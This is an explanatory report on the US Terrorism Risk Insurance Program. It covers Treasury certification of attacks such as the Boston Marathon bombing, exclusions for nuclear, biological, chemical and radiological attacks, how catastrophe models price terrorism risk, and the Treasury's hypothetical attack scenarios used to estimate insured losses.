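Before certifying an attack, the Treasury Secretary must consult the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, who know more about the attackers and their motives. The original Act, according to the text on govinfo, required the "concurrence" of the Secretary of State and the Attorney General, so either of them could have blocked a certification. Congress replaced this with consultation in 2015. The Treasury Secretary must make the decision personally, and no court can review it. The definition doesn't require the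 Secretary to certify an attack that meets the conditions, or even to consider one.

### Why Congress included domestic attackers

The 2002 Act covered only attacks by people acting on behalf of a foreign person or foreign interest. Congress removed that requirement in 2007, which Webel describes as the program's only expansion since 2002.

Congress probably had two problems in mind. First, under the original rule, a truck bomb planted by Americans, like the one that destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, would have fallen outside the program, even though the same bomb planted by al-Qaeda would have qualified and caused insurers the same loss. Second, insurers only had to offer cover for attacks the Secretary could certify, so they could have excluded such a bombing by Americans from their policies.

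The old rule would also have been hard to apply to people who live in the United States and adopt a foreign group's cause without taking its orders. The Secretary would have had to decide whether they were acting on the group's behalf, perhaps before investigators had found out. The Boston Marathon bombing six years later would have raised this problem.

### The Boston Marathon bombing

On April 15, 2013, two brothers set off homemade bombs near the finish line of the Boston Marathon. The explosions killed three people, injured more than 260 and damaged nearby property, according to Insurance Journal (2023). Police closed off whole blocks during the investigation, so businesses could lose trade even if the bombs had not damaged their premises.

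The Boston bombing injured hundreds of people, but its insured property losses were too small for certification. By late January 2014, the state's 25 largest insurers and its insurer of last resort had reported 207 property and casualty claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Treasury Hasn’t Determined Boston Bombing Was ‘Act of Terrorism’ Under TRIA* (2014). InsureReinsure cites a report by Massachusetts regulators that put the cost at $1.9 million, while Risk & Insurance's *Boston Bombing* reports that the regulators put it at around $2.5 million. The higher figure is about half the $5 million minimum for certification. Treasury & Risk (2014), citing an executive at the insurance broker Marsh, reported that insurers had also paid $23 million for health care, but the program doesn't cover health insurance.

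Certification mattered to policyholders who had declined terrorism cover, because many of their policies excluded "certified" acts of terrorism. If the Secretary certified the bombing, the exclusion would apply and their insurers would owe nothing for most of the damage. Otherwise, their insurers would have to cover it like any other explosion. About 40 percent of businesses had not bought terrorism cover, according to Congressional Research Service figures in the National Law Review. A Chicago lawyer told Risk & Insurance that the lack of certification was a win for policyholders, particularly small businesses.

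But WGBH, a public broadcaster in Boston, reported that some businesses had claimed under their terrorism cover and insurers had not paid because the government did not consider the bombing terrorism. According to InsureReinsure, payment depended on each policy's wording, and cover that matched the Act's definition was unlikely to pay. The table shows the usual results for property damage.

| Policyholder | If the Secretary certifies | If the Secretary does not certify |
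|---|---|---|
| Has terrorism cover within an ordinary policy | Insurer pays | Insurer pays, unless the policy excludes other terrorism |
| Declined it, and the policy excludes certified acts | Insurer does not pay, except for fire damage in some states | Insurer pays |
| Has a separate policy for certified acts only | Insurer pays | Insurer does not pay under that policy |

The Treasury reviewed the Boston Marathon bombing internally but announced neither that review nor its decision against a formal one, according to Insurance Journal's *A Look Back at Boston Marathon Bombing Insurance Claims* (2023). In September 2014, seventeen months after the attack, a spokesperson said only that the Secretary "has not determined" that there had been an act of terrorism. The Treasury made no further public statement.

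*A Look Back* attributes the outcome to losses below $5 million, but another Insurance Journal article published weeks later reported that the industry and the public never learned the reason. The regulators' figures make the first explanation likely, since the Act barred the Secretary from certifying an attack with losses that small. If so, the decision was correct, and the Treasury could have explained it briefly once the claims were in.

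Risk managers complained in Insurance Journal's *Boston Bombing Lesson* (2015) that the silence left "many policyholders in limbo". It also put insurers in a difficult position, because most states have adopted some form of a model rule that gives an insurer 21 days to accept or reject a claim once the customer has documented the loss. If an insurer paid a customer who had declined terrorism cover, it might later find that it had owed nothing, but if it refused to pay, it might break state law.

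This problem can be overstated, because insurers can get more time under the model rule if they notify the customer. The U.S. Treasury's 2015 study, *The Process for Certifying an “Act of Terrorism”*, noted that commenters who cited the Boston Marathon bombing had offered no evidence that it had destabilized the market. The bombing led to only about 200 claims, so it is unlikely to have had that effect.

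### Nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks

The Secretary can certify an attack with a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological (NBCR) weapon in the same way as a conventional bombing. But most commercial policies exclude damage from these weapons, so the federal government might pay little even if the attack is certified.

Suppose a radiological "dirty bomb" contaminates a business district and causes $10 billion of damage, but insurance policies exclude all but $150 million of it. The attack would pass the $5 million floor because excluded losses count toward it. It would not reach the $200 million program trigger, which counts only insured losses. The government would pay nothing through the program, and property owners would bear almost all of the loss.

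The state rules on workers' compensation and fire also apply to these attacks. After an attack on a chemical plant, its insurers might therefore owe nothing for contamination but still have to pay for injured employees and, in some states, for fire damage.

Insurers also sell some NBCR cover voluntarily. Each year the Federal Insurance Office asks them what share of their policy limits falls under policies that do not totally exclude NBCR damage. Its 2026 report found that this share rose for property insurance in most categories of insurer between 2023 and 2025, and that every category provided some cover. The shares for liability insurance were similar. They were higher among captives (insurers that companies set up to cover their own risks) and foreign insurers selling specialist policies in the United States than among ordinary US insurers.

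These figures probably overstate protection, since a policy that covers only one kind of NBCR damage does not "totally exclude" it. The office also thinks that cover in large cities is likely to be far scarcer than the national figures suggest, because a single attack there could affect so many of an insurer's customers. Private reinsurers are less willing to share NBCR losses than conventional ones. Much of the reinsurance they sell for NBCR property damage goes to captives, which make up a small part of the market. Marsh told the office that several insurers now offer separate NBCR policies and that it expected more to do so soon, though as a broker it profits from arranging such policies.

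Insurance groups argue that the program isn't responsible for the gap, because insurers also exclude nuclear and chemical accidents. Webel quotes a 2008 finding by Congress's auditor that insurers were unwilling to offer NBCR cover because of "uncertainties about the risk" and the potential for catastrophic losses. Between 2005 and 2008, some members of Congress introduced bills with different terms for these attacks, but none became law. The Federal Insurance Office believes that changing how the program shares NBCR losses could encourage more cover while increasing federal exposure. Under the present terms, the government would pay 80 percent of losses above the deductible, but most insurers still exclude these attacks, as they are allowed to do.

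### An official's judgment or an automatic trigger?

An automatic trigger would start federal payments when a measurable event occurred, such as insured losses above a certain sum. Policyholders and insurers would know whether payments would start as soon as the losses were added up, and no official could delay or refuse a decision. Many insurers would accept a deadline for an official decision instead. Of nine written comments that the U.S. Treasury received for its 2015 study, seven supported a set timeline or described one as reasonable, with suggestions ranging from under 30 days to 90.

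The financial effects of certification strengthen the case for limiting the Secretary's discretion. Suppose a bombing, the only attack that year, does $50 million of insured damage, $20 million of it to businesses that declined terrorism cover and whose policies exclude certified acts. If the Secretary does not certify the attack, insurers owe all $50 million. If the Secretary certifies it, insurers owe $30 million, the businesses bear the other $20 million, and the Treasury pays nothing because losses are below the program trigger. After a much larger attack, certification would also commit the government to paying claims. A Secretary under pressure to protect the budget would have a reason to refuse, and insurers could not appeal.

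The argument for relying on judgment is that someone has to establish motive to separate terrorism from accidents and ordinary crime. A trigger based on losses alone would make the government share the cost of every large factory explosion, though insurers already cover such accidents without government help. Even the exclusions of early 2002, which had a $25 million threshold, needed a definition of terrorism, and regulators disputed it. If no official decided, insurers and customers would argue about motive in court, which could take longer than waiting for the Treasury to decide.

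The Treasury also argued in 2015 that a rigid deadline could force a final decision on poor evidence. Investigators might not have identified the attackers by then, or might need to keep their findings secret for a prosecution. Losses also take time to emerge. The Insurance Services Office told the Treasury that six months was the soonest anyone could estimate workers' compensation losses with fairly high confidence. That uncertainty matters when losses are near the $5 million threshold, but much less after an attack that has plainly caused billions of dollars in damage.

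A certification deadline also needs a rule for what happens if the Secretary misses it. Under the House Financial Services Committee's *TRIA Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), an attack that the Secretary had not certified within 90 days of public notice could never qualify. That would give policyholders certainty, but insurers could lose their federal protection if an investigation was slow.

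The Treasury chose to improve communication rather than accept a deadline. Its current rules, which CustomsMobile reproduces, do not limit how long a review may take, but they require a public notice within 30 days of its start, followed by updates. If the review finds that an attack meets the conditions, the Secretary has another 30 days, or as long as is practicable, to consult the other two officials.

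They also would not have required an announcement after the Boston bombing, for which the Treasury never began a formal review. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Treasury still had no duty to tell the public when it was considering whether to start a review. Most of the five insurers the GAO interviewed feared that the same silence after another attack would leave them unsure which claims to pay. The GAO also found that the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security understood the department's role in the consultation differently and had no written agreement. The Treasury accepted recommendations to fix both problems.

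## How do insurers price terrorism without a loss record?

Insurers have to price terrorism cover before anyone knows whether the Treasury Secretary will have an attack to certify. According to Woo's *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment*, insurers before September 2001 set prices by supply and demand rather than by calculating from past claims. They also surveyed the security of each site and limited how much they covered in one place, so that no single attack could cost them too much.

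Woo, a mathematician, designed the terrorism model that Risk Management Solutions (RMS), which models catastrophes for insurers, launched in September 2002, Insurance Journal reported. Two competitors, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT, released terrorism models the same year, according to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter (2014). By 2006, nearly every insurer with much terrorism exposure was using such a model, an RMS manager said in Business Insurance's *WTC attack drives efforts to quantify terrorism risks* (2006). These models have been much more useful for estimating the cost of an attack than the frequency of attacks.

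### How a terrorism model works

A terrorism model is a long list of imagined attacks. For each one, the modelers estimate the loss it would cause, L, and the probability that it happens in a given year, p. Multiplying the two and adding up the results gives the expected annual loss:

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

*Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005), a study from the research organization RAND, urged the Department of Homeland Security to define terrorism risk in much the same way when distributing money. It also recommended using estimates that would hold up despite uncertainty about the threat.

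The modelers build the list of possible attacks by pairing targets with weapons. LaTourrette and Willis (2007), in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling For Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis*, described the RMS model of the time, which had more than 3,000 US targets and 37 modes of attack. (RMS sponsored the RAND center where they worked.) RMS chose places where an attack could cause over $1 billion of economic loss, kill more than 100 people, injure 500 or do great symbolic damage. The attacks included a 600-pound bomb, a hijacked airliner, a burning gasoline tanker, smallpox and a five-kiloton nuclear bomb.

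An insurer enters the address, value and terms of each of its policies. The software works out what every imagined attack would cost the insurer after customers' deductibles and policy limits. It produces the expected annual loss and an exceedance curve, which gives the probability that the year's losses will exceed a given amount. An insurer might learn, for example, that it has a 1 in 250 chance of losing more than $300 million in a year, and that insuring one more tower would raise this to 1 in 200.

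### Estimating the damage

Woo considered the damage from a given attack an engineering problem, similar to estimating what a windstorm or earthquake would do. RMS calculates a footprint for each weapon, meaning the area it would affect and how severely. A 600-pound bomb causes damage within tens of meters, while the footprint of a nuclear bomb or an outdoor anthrax release can cover several hundred square kilometers. RMS then combines the footprint with data on the height, age and construction of the buildings inside it, and on how many people work there. A bomb does less damage to a newer steel building than to an older masonry one.

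None of this requires a long history of terrorism. The blast from a ton of explosive doesn't depend on who set it off, so engineers can learn about it from accidents and weapons tests.

The estimates still differ from model to model. Mitchell and Silke (2023), in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models in the Insurance Sector*, compared the three that insurers commonly used: the RMS model, AIR's Touchstone and Guy Carpenter's Sunstone. RMS and AIR adjust the damage for each building's height, construction and use. Sunstone draws rings around the explosion and applies the same percentage loss to every building within a ring, from 100 percent at the center to 1 percent at the edge. Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, but the paper calls Sunstone's damage estimates the least advanced of the three. Where the models simulate arson, none of them accounts for fire spreading beyond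 its immediate target, which is a notable gap given the part fire played at the World Trade Center.

Engineers can calculate an upper limit on the damage from one weapon at one address, but not on the scale of what terrorists might attempt. Woo (2013) told Congress in *Testimony on Terrorism Insurance Risk Modeling* that the potential loss had no intrinsic limit, and that an early version of the September 11 plot had included more planes that would hit towers in Chicago and Los Angeles. An individual insurer is in a better position than the industry as a whole because it owes no more than the limits of its policies in the affected area, except in workers' compensation.

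### Estimating the likelihood

Major (2002), in *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, argued that human intelligence and intent separate terrorism from other catastrophes. Terrorists who find one building well guarded may attack another, whereas a storm, as an Insurance Journal article on the paper put it, doesn't change course to avoid a seawall. Major proposed borrowing methods from wartime research, including game theory, the mathematics of opponents who anticipate each other's choices. Major thought even a very simple model could be useful, but only if the modelers had access to experts on terrorism.

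Woo's model starts with experts, who rank cities and types of target in tiers according to how attractive they are to al-Qaeda. To turn ranks into numbers, Woo assumed that each step down the ranking reduces a target's attractiveness by a constant ratio, an idea taken from the psychology of perception. The model also assumes that terrorists follow the path of least resistance. Defenders concentrate on the most attractive targets, so attackers will sometimes prefer less attractive ones. The result is a short formula for the probability P that an attack will hit a given category of target:

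log P = a − b₁C − b₂T

C is the city's tier and T is the tier of the target type, with 1 as the most attractive. b₁ and b₂ determine how quickly the probability falls from one tier to the next. If each step down in city tier halves the probability, an attack on a fourth-tier city is one-eighth as likely as an attack on the same type of target in a first-tier city. Woo compared the formula to one seismologists use to relate the number of earthquakes to their magnitude. Seismologists can fit their formula to thousands of recorded earthquakes, whereas Woo proposed using expert judgment to fill the gaps in sparse data.

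The formula gives only relative likelihoods. In the RMS model that LaTourrette and Willis described, an attack, if one occurred, had an 89 percent chance of striking one of ten cities. To estimate how likely an attack was, RMS asked experts twice a year about the chance of any attack in the next year, of several coordinated attacks, of further attacks and of an attack succeeding. It published optimistic, standard and pessimistic versions, which reflected different readings of the same intelligence.

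Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of a successful large attack this year, a 25 percent chance that it would be in a particular city, a 2 percent chance that it would then hit a particular building, and a 20 percent chance that the weapon would be a one-ton bomb. Multiplying these gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of that bomb at that building. If that attack would cost the insurer $400 million, it adds $40,000 to the expected annual loss.

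If the experts had put the overall chance of an attack at 20 percent instead of 10, the $40,000 would have been $80,000, and every other figure in the model would have doubled too. The buildings would still rank in the same order of risk. A model can therefore help insurers decide which customers should pay more, even if it is badly wrong about what they should all pay in total.

LaTourrette and Willis estimated the annual US loss from terrorism at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion under the standard outlook, depending on the value they placed on deaths and injuries. To allow for uncertainty about the threat, they also halved and doubled the loss, which widened the range to $1.35 billion to $10.4 billion.

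AIR and Guy Carpenter estimate attack frequencies in other ways, according to Mitchell and Silke, who relied on the modelers' own technical documents, some of them from 2012 and 2014. AIR uses the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts gives estimates in rounds and revises them after seeing the group's answers. Its experts come from the FBI, the CIA and the Departments of Defense and Energy. They break each kind of plot into steps and estimate the resources, skill and time each step needs and its chance of success.

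Sunstone relies more on a public database of past attacks. An attack in the last five years counts as 0.65 of an attack, one between five and ten years old as 0.25, one between ten and 25 years old as 0.08, and anything older as 0.02. Analysts scale the results to the number of recent attacks in the region and then adjust each figure by up to 20 percent using their own judgment. On that schedule, the weight of the September 11 attacks would have fallen by three-quarters in September 2026, 25 years after they happened, even though nothing about the threat changed that month.

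Mitchell and Silke see a more basic problem with this approach. The database mostly records attacks that terrorists managed to carry out, so an analyst can't tell whether a decade with few attacks had fewer plots or better policing.

### Can counterterrorism narrow the range?

Woo has long argued that good policing makes the frequency of large attacks easier to estimate. In the 2002 paper, Woo divided time into periods of relaxed and strict security. In the simplest version, large attacks succeed only when security is relaxed, at a rate of U per year, and each success starts a strict period, which ends at a rate of V per year. The long-run frequency of large attacks is then UV/(U + V). If terrorists succeeded once every two years under relaxed security, and strict periods lasted ten years on average, large attacks would come about once every 12 years. If strict periods lasted 20 years, large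 attacks would come about once every 22 years.

Woo testified in 2013 that terrorism insurance is "essentially insurance against the failure of counter-terrorism." Large attacks usually need many people, and each participant gives the police another way to discover the plot. RMS estimated that the authorities would stop 26 percent of plots by a lone attacker, 46 percent by two people, 78 percent by five and 95 percent by ten. In these estimates, each extra person multiplies the chance of escaping detection by about 0.74.

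This is a good reason to believe that very large attacks are much rarer than small ones, but it is less helpful for deciding how much rarer. Under the rule, a plot with 19 members, the number of hijackers on September 11, would have about a 1 in 300 chance of going undetected. If the multiplier were 0.80 instead of 0.74, the chance would be about 1 in 70. Woo could list only a handful of major plots that the authorities had failed to stop in Western countries since 2001, which is far too few to tell 0.74 from 0.80. The probability of an attack also depends on how many plots begin, which the rule does not estimate.

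Woo, who works for RMS, which sells one of the models, told Congress that they had reached a new level of "validation and maturity." The independent evidence is weaker. Mitchell and Silke found that the models' basic workings had changed little since their release, and that their different approaches could lead to entirely different prices for the same buildings. As a next step, they proposed running all three models on one standard set of policies. The RMS and AIR models leave out bombs of less than about 200 kilograms on the grounds that these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses, so attacks with far smaller bombs, such as the Boston Marathon bombing, offer little help in testing them.

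Expert opinion can also change without new losses. In 2005, RMS slightly lowered its estimated risk of an attack on US soil but raised its estimated risk of an extreme attack over the next five years, according to Insurance Journal's *RMS Model Shows Increased Risk of Extreme U.S. Terrorism Losses* (2005). The experts may have been right both times, but there have been too few attacks since then to tell.

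### Limiting the loss

Insurers have responded by capping the total amount they cover within a small area, because they can estimate that amount better. Mitchell and Silke report that the most common areas are a postal code and a circle with a radius of 250 meters (about 50 acres).

An insurer's limit on terrorism exposure can also leave a customer short of fire cover. Suppose an insurer accepts no more than $300 million of exposure in any such circle and already has $260 million around a downtown square when a developer there asks for a $100 million policy. The terrorism offer has to match the rest of the policy, so the insurer can't offer $100 million for fire and $40 million for terrorism. It can limit the whole policy to $40 million, buy reinsurance for the excess, turn the developer away, or offer the full amount and hope the developer declines the terrorism part.

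RMS's software lays a grid of circles that do not overlap. Two insured towers close together can therefore fall into different circles or into the gaps between circles, and the insurer may miss its largest concentration. AIR and Guy Carpenter instead center the circles on clusters of insured buildings.

Insurers also estimate a probable maximum loss, the most they expect to lose in a severe but plausible event. An insurer might calculate the damage from a five-ton truck bomb at the worst possible address among its policies, and keep that loss below a set share of its surplus. It still has to judge frequency when it decides which events are plausible. Woo pointed out that insurers would sell much less earthquake cover in Manhattan if they set their limits by a magnitude 7 earthquake there, which might cause several hundred billion dollars of economic loss. They ignore that earthquake because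 they think it is too unlikely. Seismologists can give them a reason to ignore it, but an insurer that ignores a ten-ton bomb is relying on the experts' judgment or its own.

These limits make cover harder to get for the customers who most want it. Woo noted that demand is strongest in the centers of the largest cities, where terrorists are most likely to strike, and that a commercial insurer can't build much of a business without selling cover there. An insurer also can't offset a concentration in Manhattan with policies in Nebraska as easily as it could for hurricanes, because few Nebraska businesses worry about terrorism. The rating agency A.M. Best considers insurers' terrorism exposure in 26 metropolitan areas, which gives insurers another reason to limit these concentrations.

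### What the federal share changes

The backstop lets an insurer accept more exposure without knowing any more about the threat. For example, suppose an insurer with $1 billion of eligible premium could lose $2 billion in one certified attack. Under the program's loss-sharing formula, it would pay $560 million and the government $1.44 billion. The insurer believes the annual probability of such an attack is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. The last row of the table assumes, as in the earlier example of a rare loss, that investors charge 10 percent a year for the money the insurer must keep available.

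| | Without the program | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the attack happens | $2 billion | $560 million |
| Expected annual loss at 1 in 1,000 | $2 million | $0.56 million |
| Expected annual loss at 1 in 100 | $20 million | $5.6 million |
| Difference between the two estimates | $18 million | about $5 million |
| Annual cost of capital | $200 million | $56 million |

The higher estimate is still ten times the lower one, but choosing the wrong one would cause a smaller pricing error. If the insurer charged for a 1 in 1,000 risk and the true risk was 1 in 100, it would undercharge by about $5 million a year for a $560 million loss, instead of $18 million for a $2 billion loss. The smaller loss would also equal a little over half a year of its eligible premium, compared with two years for the larger one.

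An insurer can set a price despite such a poor estimate of frequency because the cost of capital depends on how much the insurer could lose, not on how often. With the program, capital and expected losses together come to $56.6 million a year at the lower probability and $61.6 million at the higher one, a difference of only 9 percent. The example exaggerates the effect, because the same capital also supports the insurer's fire and hurricane policies. If terrorism coverage had to bear only a tenth of the capital cost, the two totals would be about $6.2 million and $11.2 million, which is still much less than a tenfold difference.

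Uncertainty about the odds of an attack adds to the premium. Woo (2005) argued in *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* that insurers are more hesitant to risk their capital on an estimate when they have less confidence in it. The federal share reduces the amount they have to risk, but only for large losses. An attack that costs this insurer $150 million is below its $200 million deductible, so the insurer bears the whole loss and all the uncertainty about how likely it is.

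### What insurers charge

Most businesses buy terrorism cover as part of an ordinary commercial policy, and the insurer usually sets the charge as a percentage of the premium. Where insurers charged for the cover, the Federal Insurance Office found that the charge averaged between 2.3 and 2.8 percent of the policy's premium from 2023 to 2025. Policies that included the cover at no extra charge accounted for about 31 percent of premium in the office's 2026 survey. Marsh told the office that terrorism cover sometimes adds 2 to 4 percent to property premiums.

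Some businesses buy a separate policy that covers only terrorism, typically because insurers see them as likely targets and their ordinary insurer charges too much or offers too little cover or none. The table shows what insurers charged in 2025 for each $1 million of cover that qualifies for federal support.

| Insurer | Within an ordinary policy | Separate terrorism policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger US insurers | $20 | $484 |
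| Foreign specialist insurers | $112 | $252 |
| Captives | $565 | $892 |
| All insurers | $27 | $554 |

On average, separate cover cost about 20 times as much. It accounted for 13 percent of the terrorism premium under the program but only about 1 percent of the property cover. Even $554 is low compared with quotes from before the Act, such as the Midwestern shopping mall's, which works out at $7,500 per million. Aon, another broker, told the office that the program had reduced the price of terrorism cover for property by about 80 percent. Fading memories of September 11 and the return of capital to the industry probably also contributed to the fall.

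A better test of the federal share would compare separate policies that qualify for it with those that do not. In 2025, larger US insurers charged an average of $41,629 for a separate policy without the federal share and $18,025 for one with it. But the office did not ask how much cover the policies without it provided, so it could not tell whether customers paid more because the federal share was missing or because they bought more cover.

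### Do the prices carry information about risk?

Prices seem to partly reflect which customers are at greater risk. Businesses that insurers regard as likely targets pay far more per million dollars of cover. Places of worship pay about 3.6 percent of their premium for terrorism cover, compared with 2.2 percent for policyholders overall, counting free cover in both figures. The office suggests that the share could be higher because more places of worship buy the cover, but a higher risk of attack seems at least as likely a reason. The charge also varies by state. It is between 1 and 1.5 percent of premium in the office's lowest band and 3 percent or more in its highest.

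Even these comparisons need some care. In 2023, foreign specialist insurers charged $338 per million for terrorism coverage within ordinary policies and only $198 for separate policies, the reverse of the usual pattern. By 2025, the price within ordinary policies had fallen by two-thirds and the price for separate policies had risen by a quarter. The risk of terrorism is unlikely to have moved so sharply in opposite directions for the two groups, so changes in who bought the policies probably explain much of the shift in prices.

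A percentage charge is also a crude way to price terrorism. Suppose a Florida hotel pays $100,000 for its policy and another 2.5 percent, or $2,500, for terrorism cover. If hurricanes double the policy's price, the terrorism charge doubles to $5,000, although the hotel is no more likely to be bombed. The average percentage has stayed between 2.3 and 3.0 since 2019, which suggests that insurers are following a convention rather than regularly recalculating the threat.

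Free cover is harder to interpret because it does not necessarily mean that the insurer calculated the risk as zero. An insurer may reasonably decide that a suburban dentist's terrorism risk is too small to be worth a separate charge, or it may include the cover to win the customer. The practice resembles the free cover offered before September 2001, except that insurers now know how much they cover in each place.

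Total premiums provide a rough check on overall prices. The office estimates that insurers, excluding captives, earned $64.1 billion in terrorism premiums from 2003 to 2025, or about $2.8 billion a year. If insurers had to bear losses alone, premiums at this rate would cover a loss the size of September 11's $59 billion every 21 years, ignoring expenses, capital and smaller attacks. Even if losses that large did occur every 21 years on average, there would be about a one in three chance of going 23 years without one, so the lack of one since 2003 does not show that prices were too high.

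But the government would share that loss. On the program's 2026 terms, if it fell on insurers with combined deductibles of $10 billion, they would pay about $20 billion of it. Their premiums would then cover their share of an attack on the scale of September 11 every seven years. If such attacks came that often, the chance of seeing none in 23 years would be only about 3 percent. Most of the premium has therefore probably paid for something other than the expected cost of another September 11. It may have gone to capital, expenses, smaller attacks, profit or an allowance for not knowing the odds, but the premium total alone doesn't show how much went to each.

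## Can invented scenarios replace loss data?

In an annual survey called the data call, the Treasury asks insurers what they charge for terrorism cover. It also asks most types of insurer to estimate what an invented attack would cost them. These estimates are the closest thing the program has to a loss record for large attacks. Some researchers want the government to collect similar estimates for catastrophes involving artificial intelligence.

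### The annual data call

Congress required the survey when it extended the program in 2015. According to the Federal Insurance Office, answering was voluntary in 2016 and has been mandatory every year since. The Treasury has separate forms for larger US insurers, small US insurers, foreign specialist insurers and captives.

For the U.S. Treasury's terrorism insurance survey, a US insurer counts as small if its surplus and its eligible premium are both below $1 billion. Small insurers with less than $10 million of eligible premium don't have to respond, which exempts 350 to 400 companies with about 0.3 percent of the market. The official notice of the survey, *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), doesn't extend this exemption to captives or foreign specialists, although captives that provided no terrorism cover don't have to respond.

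The U.S. Treasury estimates that its form for larger insurers, *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), takes about 90 hours to complete. Insurers report their premiums and number of policies for each state and type of insurance, and how many customers paid for terrorism cover, got it free or declined it. They also report how much property and payroll they cover in each of 26 metropolitan areas, where their largest concentrations are, their probable maximum loss at a single location, and what reinsurance they have bought.

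Insurers send their answers to the Insurance Services Office, which drafted the terrorism exclusions of 2001 and is now the Treasury's data aggregator. It gives the Treasury either totals or figures with company names removed. The Treasury uses this data to calculate the industry retention amount and to report to Congress every two years. Since 2018, state regulators have used the same forms for their own surveys.

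Almost all larger insurers answer the Treasury's questions. The response rate among small insurers, measured by premium, may have been as low as 74 percent in 2026, but the Treasury doesn't ask them about the invented attack. It thinks their losses would hardly change the total, even if the attack badly hurt a few of them.

### Attacks in Atlanta, Newark and Ashburn

The Treasury writes a new hypothetical attack scenario every year. For the 2024 data call, the scenario was a car bomb that spread radioactive cesium through downtown Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The text, reproduced in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, the wind speed and the neighborhoods under the plume, which stretched about 10 kilometers to the northeast. Insurers had to estimate property damage, lost business and the medical costs of every insured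 worker in the area.

The 2025 call used an attack in Newark, New Jersey, and the 2026 call uses one in Ashburn, Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists seize a cargo jet and blow it up above the site with the force of 10 tons of TNT, while malware they planted earlier disables a large cloud provider across the United States. The provider restores a quarter of its service after 18 hours, half after 36 hours, three-quarters after three days and all of it after a week.

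The Treasury specifies much of the damage too. In the Ashburn scenario, the blast destroys all property within 100 meters, half the property by value between 100 and 300 meters, and a quarter between 300 and 500 meters. An insurer that covers $200 million of property in the inner ring, $100 million in the middle ring and $40 million in the outer ring would report $260 million of blast damage, before adding fire, lost business and injuries. The insurer needs to know what it has insured there and on what terms, but it doesn't have to judge how powerful the bomb would be.

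Insurers then split their total into the parts that they, their reinsurers and the government would pay. The table adds up the results that the Federal Insurance Office published in 2024 and 2026, in billions of dollars. The last column shows the surcharges that commercial policyholders would later pay.

| Scenario | Insured loss | Insurers pay | Reinsurers pay | Government pays | Surcharges at 140% |
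|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta (2024 call) | 10.1 | 4.7 | 0.9 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| Newark (2025 call) | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ashburn (2026 call) | 14.6 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 6.8 |

The cloud outage accounts for about $12.9 billion of the Ashburn loss. That figure is probably too high for any single attack, because the Treasury told each insurer to assume that the attack disabled whichever cloud provider would cost that insurer the most. If two insurers' customers mostly depend on different providers, the total includes losses from both outages, even though the scenario's attack causes only one.

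Other choices make the totals too low. The totals leave out small insurers, uninsured damage and customers' own deductibles. Except in 2020, the Treasury has also left out liability claims, because insurers can't easily predict whom victims would sue over an attack that someone else committed.

Even so, the answers revealed how much of the federal money could go to captives, which premium data alone would not have shown. Captives earned only about 5 percent of eligible premium in 2023, but they would receive 96 percent of the federal money after the Atlanta attack and 98 percent after the Newark attack. The main reason is that an insurer's deductible depends on its premium. A captive that collects $5 million a year and insures a single $500 million building has a deductible of only $1 million. If terrorists destroyed the building, the captive would pay $100.8 million and the government $399.2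 million. Captives probably also bear much of the Atlanta loss because they are more likely than ordinary insurers to cover radiological damage. In the Ashburn scenario, the cloud outage pushes some larger insurers past their deductibles as well, and the captives' share of federal money falls to 46 percent.

In all three cases, the Treasury would recover everything it paid, because the losses are far below the industry retention amount. The scenarios therefore test the part of the program that works like a loan. They don't show what would happen after an attack large enough to leave taxpayers with a permanent cost, or one above the $100 billion cap.

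### A $240 billion loss at a nuclear plant

Separately from the data call, the Treasury has modeled a much larger disaster. It obtained access to commercial terrorism models in 2021 and used them to study attacks on Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant 36 miles north of Midtown Manhattan, as if the plant were still running. The Federal Insurance Office's 2024 report gives the results.

In the milder scenario, terrorists crash an airliner into a reactor but the safety systems survive, and the property loss is $3.9 billion. In the worse one, armed attackers disable the safety systems, radiation escapes for several days while the wind blows south, and damage to other people's property comes to $240.8 billion. The model also estimates 391,740 injured workers but only 24 immediate worker deaths, because it assumes most people in the plume's path evacuate.

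Very little of this loss would reach the program, since most property policies exclude nuclear damage. Insured workers' compensation claims would come to about $3.8 billion. The plant's insurers would owe at most $500 million for liability and $2.75 billion for damage to the plant, plus a smaller sum for lost power sales. Excluding lost power sales, the total is about $7 billion, or 3 percent of the $240.8 billion. The nuclear industry would owe up to another $15.5 billion under a separate law, and Congress would have to decide whether to pay the rest.

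Nuclear power is one of the few risks for which modeled losses can be compared with other evidence. Government studies in 1957 and 1975 modeled accidents at what was probably the same site. Adjusted for inflation, their property losses were about a third of the Treasury's, and they predicted about a tenth as many injuries, but the 1957 study allowed for up to 3,400 deaths. The Fukushima accident of 2011 had cost an estimated $191 billion in cleanup and compensation by 2017 and caused no immediate deaths from radiation. By that comparison, the Treasury's damage figure looks reasonable and the early death estimates look much too high. Accidents can help check estimates of the cost of sabotage, but not of how often it will happen. The office concludes that nobody should treat modeled results as "rigid loss or casualty estimates."

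### Observed, imagined and unimagined catastrophes

Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and three students based a general method on the Atlanta text. They had in mind catastrophes caused by frontier AI (the most advanced AI systems), for which they think data is even scarcer than for terrorism. An insurer in 2002 knew what a truck bomb was but could not say how likely one was. With AI, analysts may not even have thought of the events whose probabilities they want to estimate.

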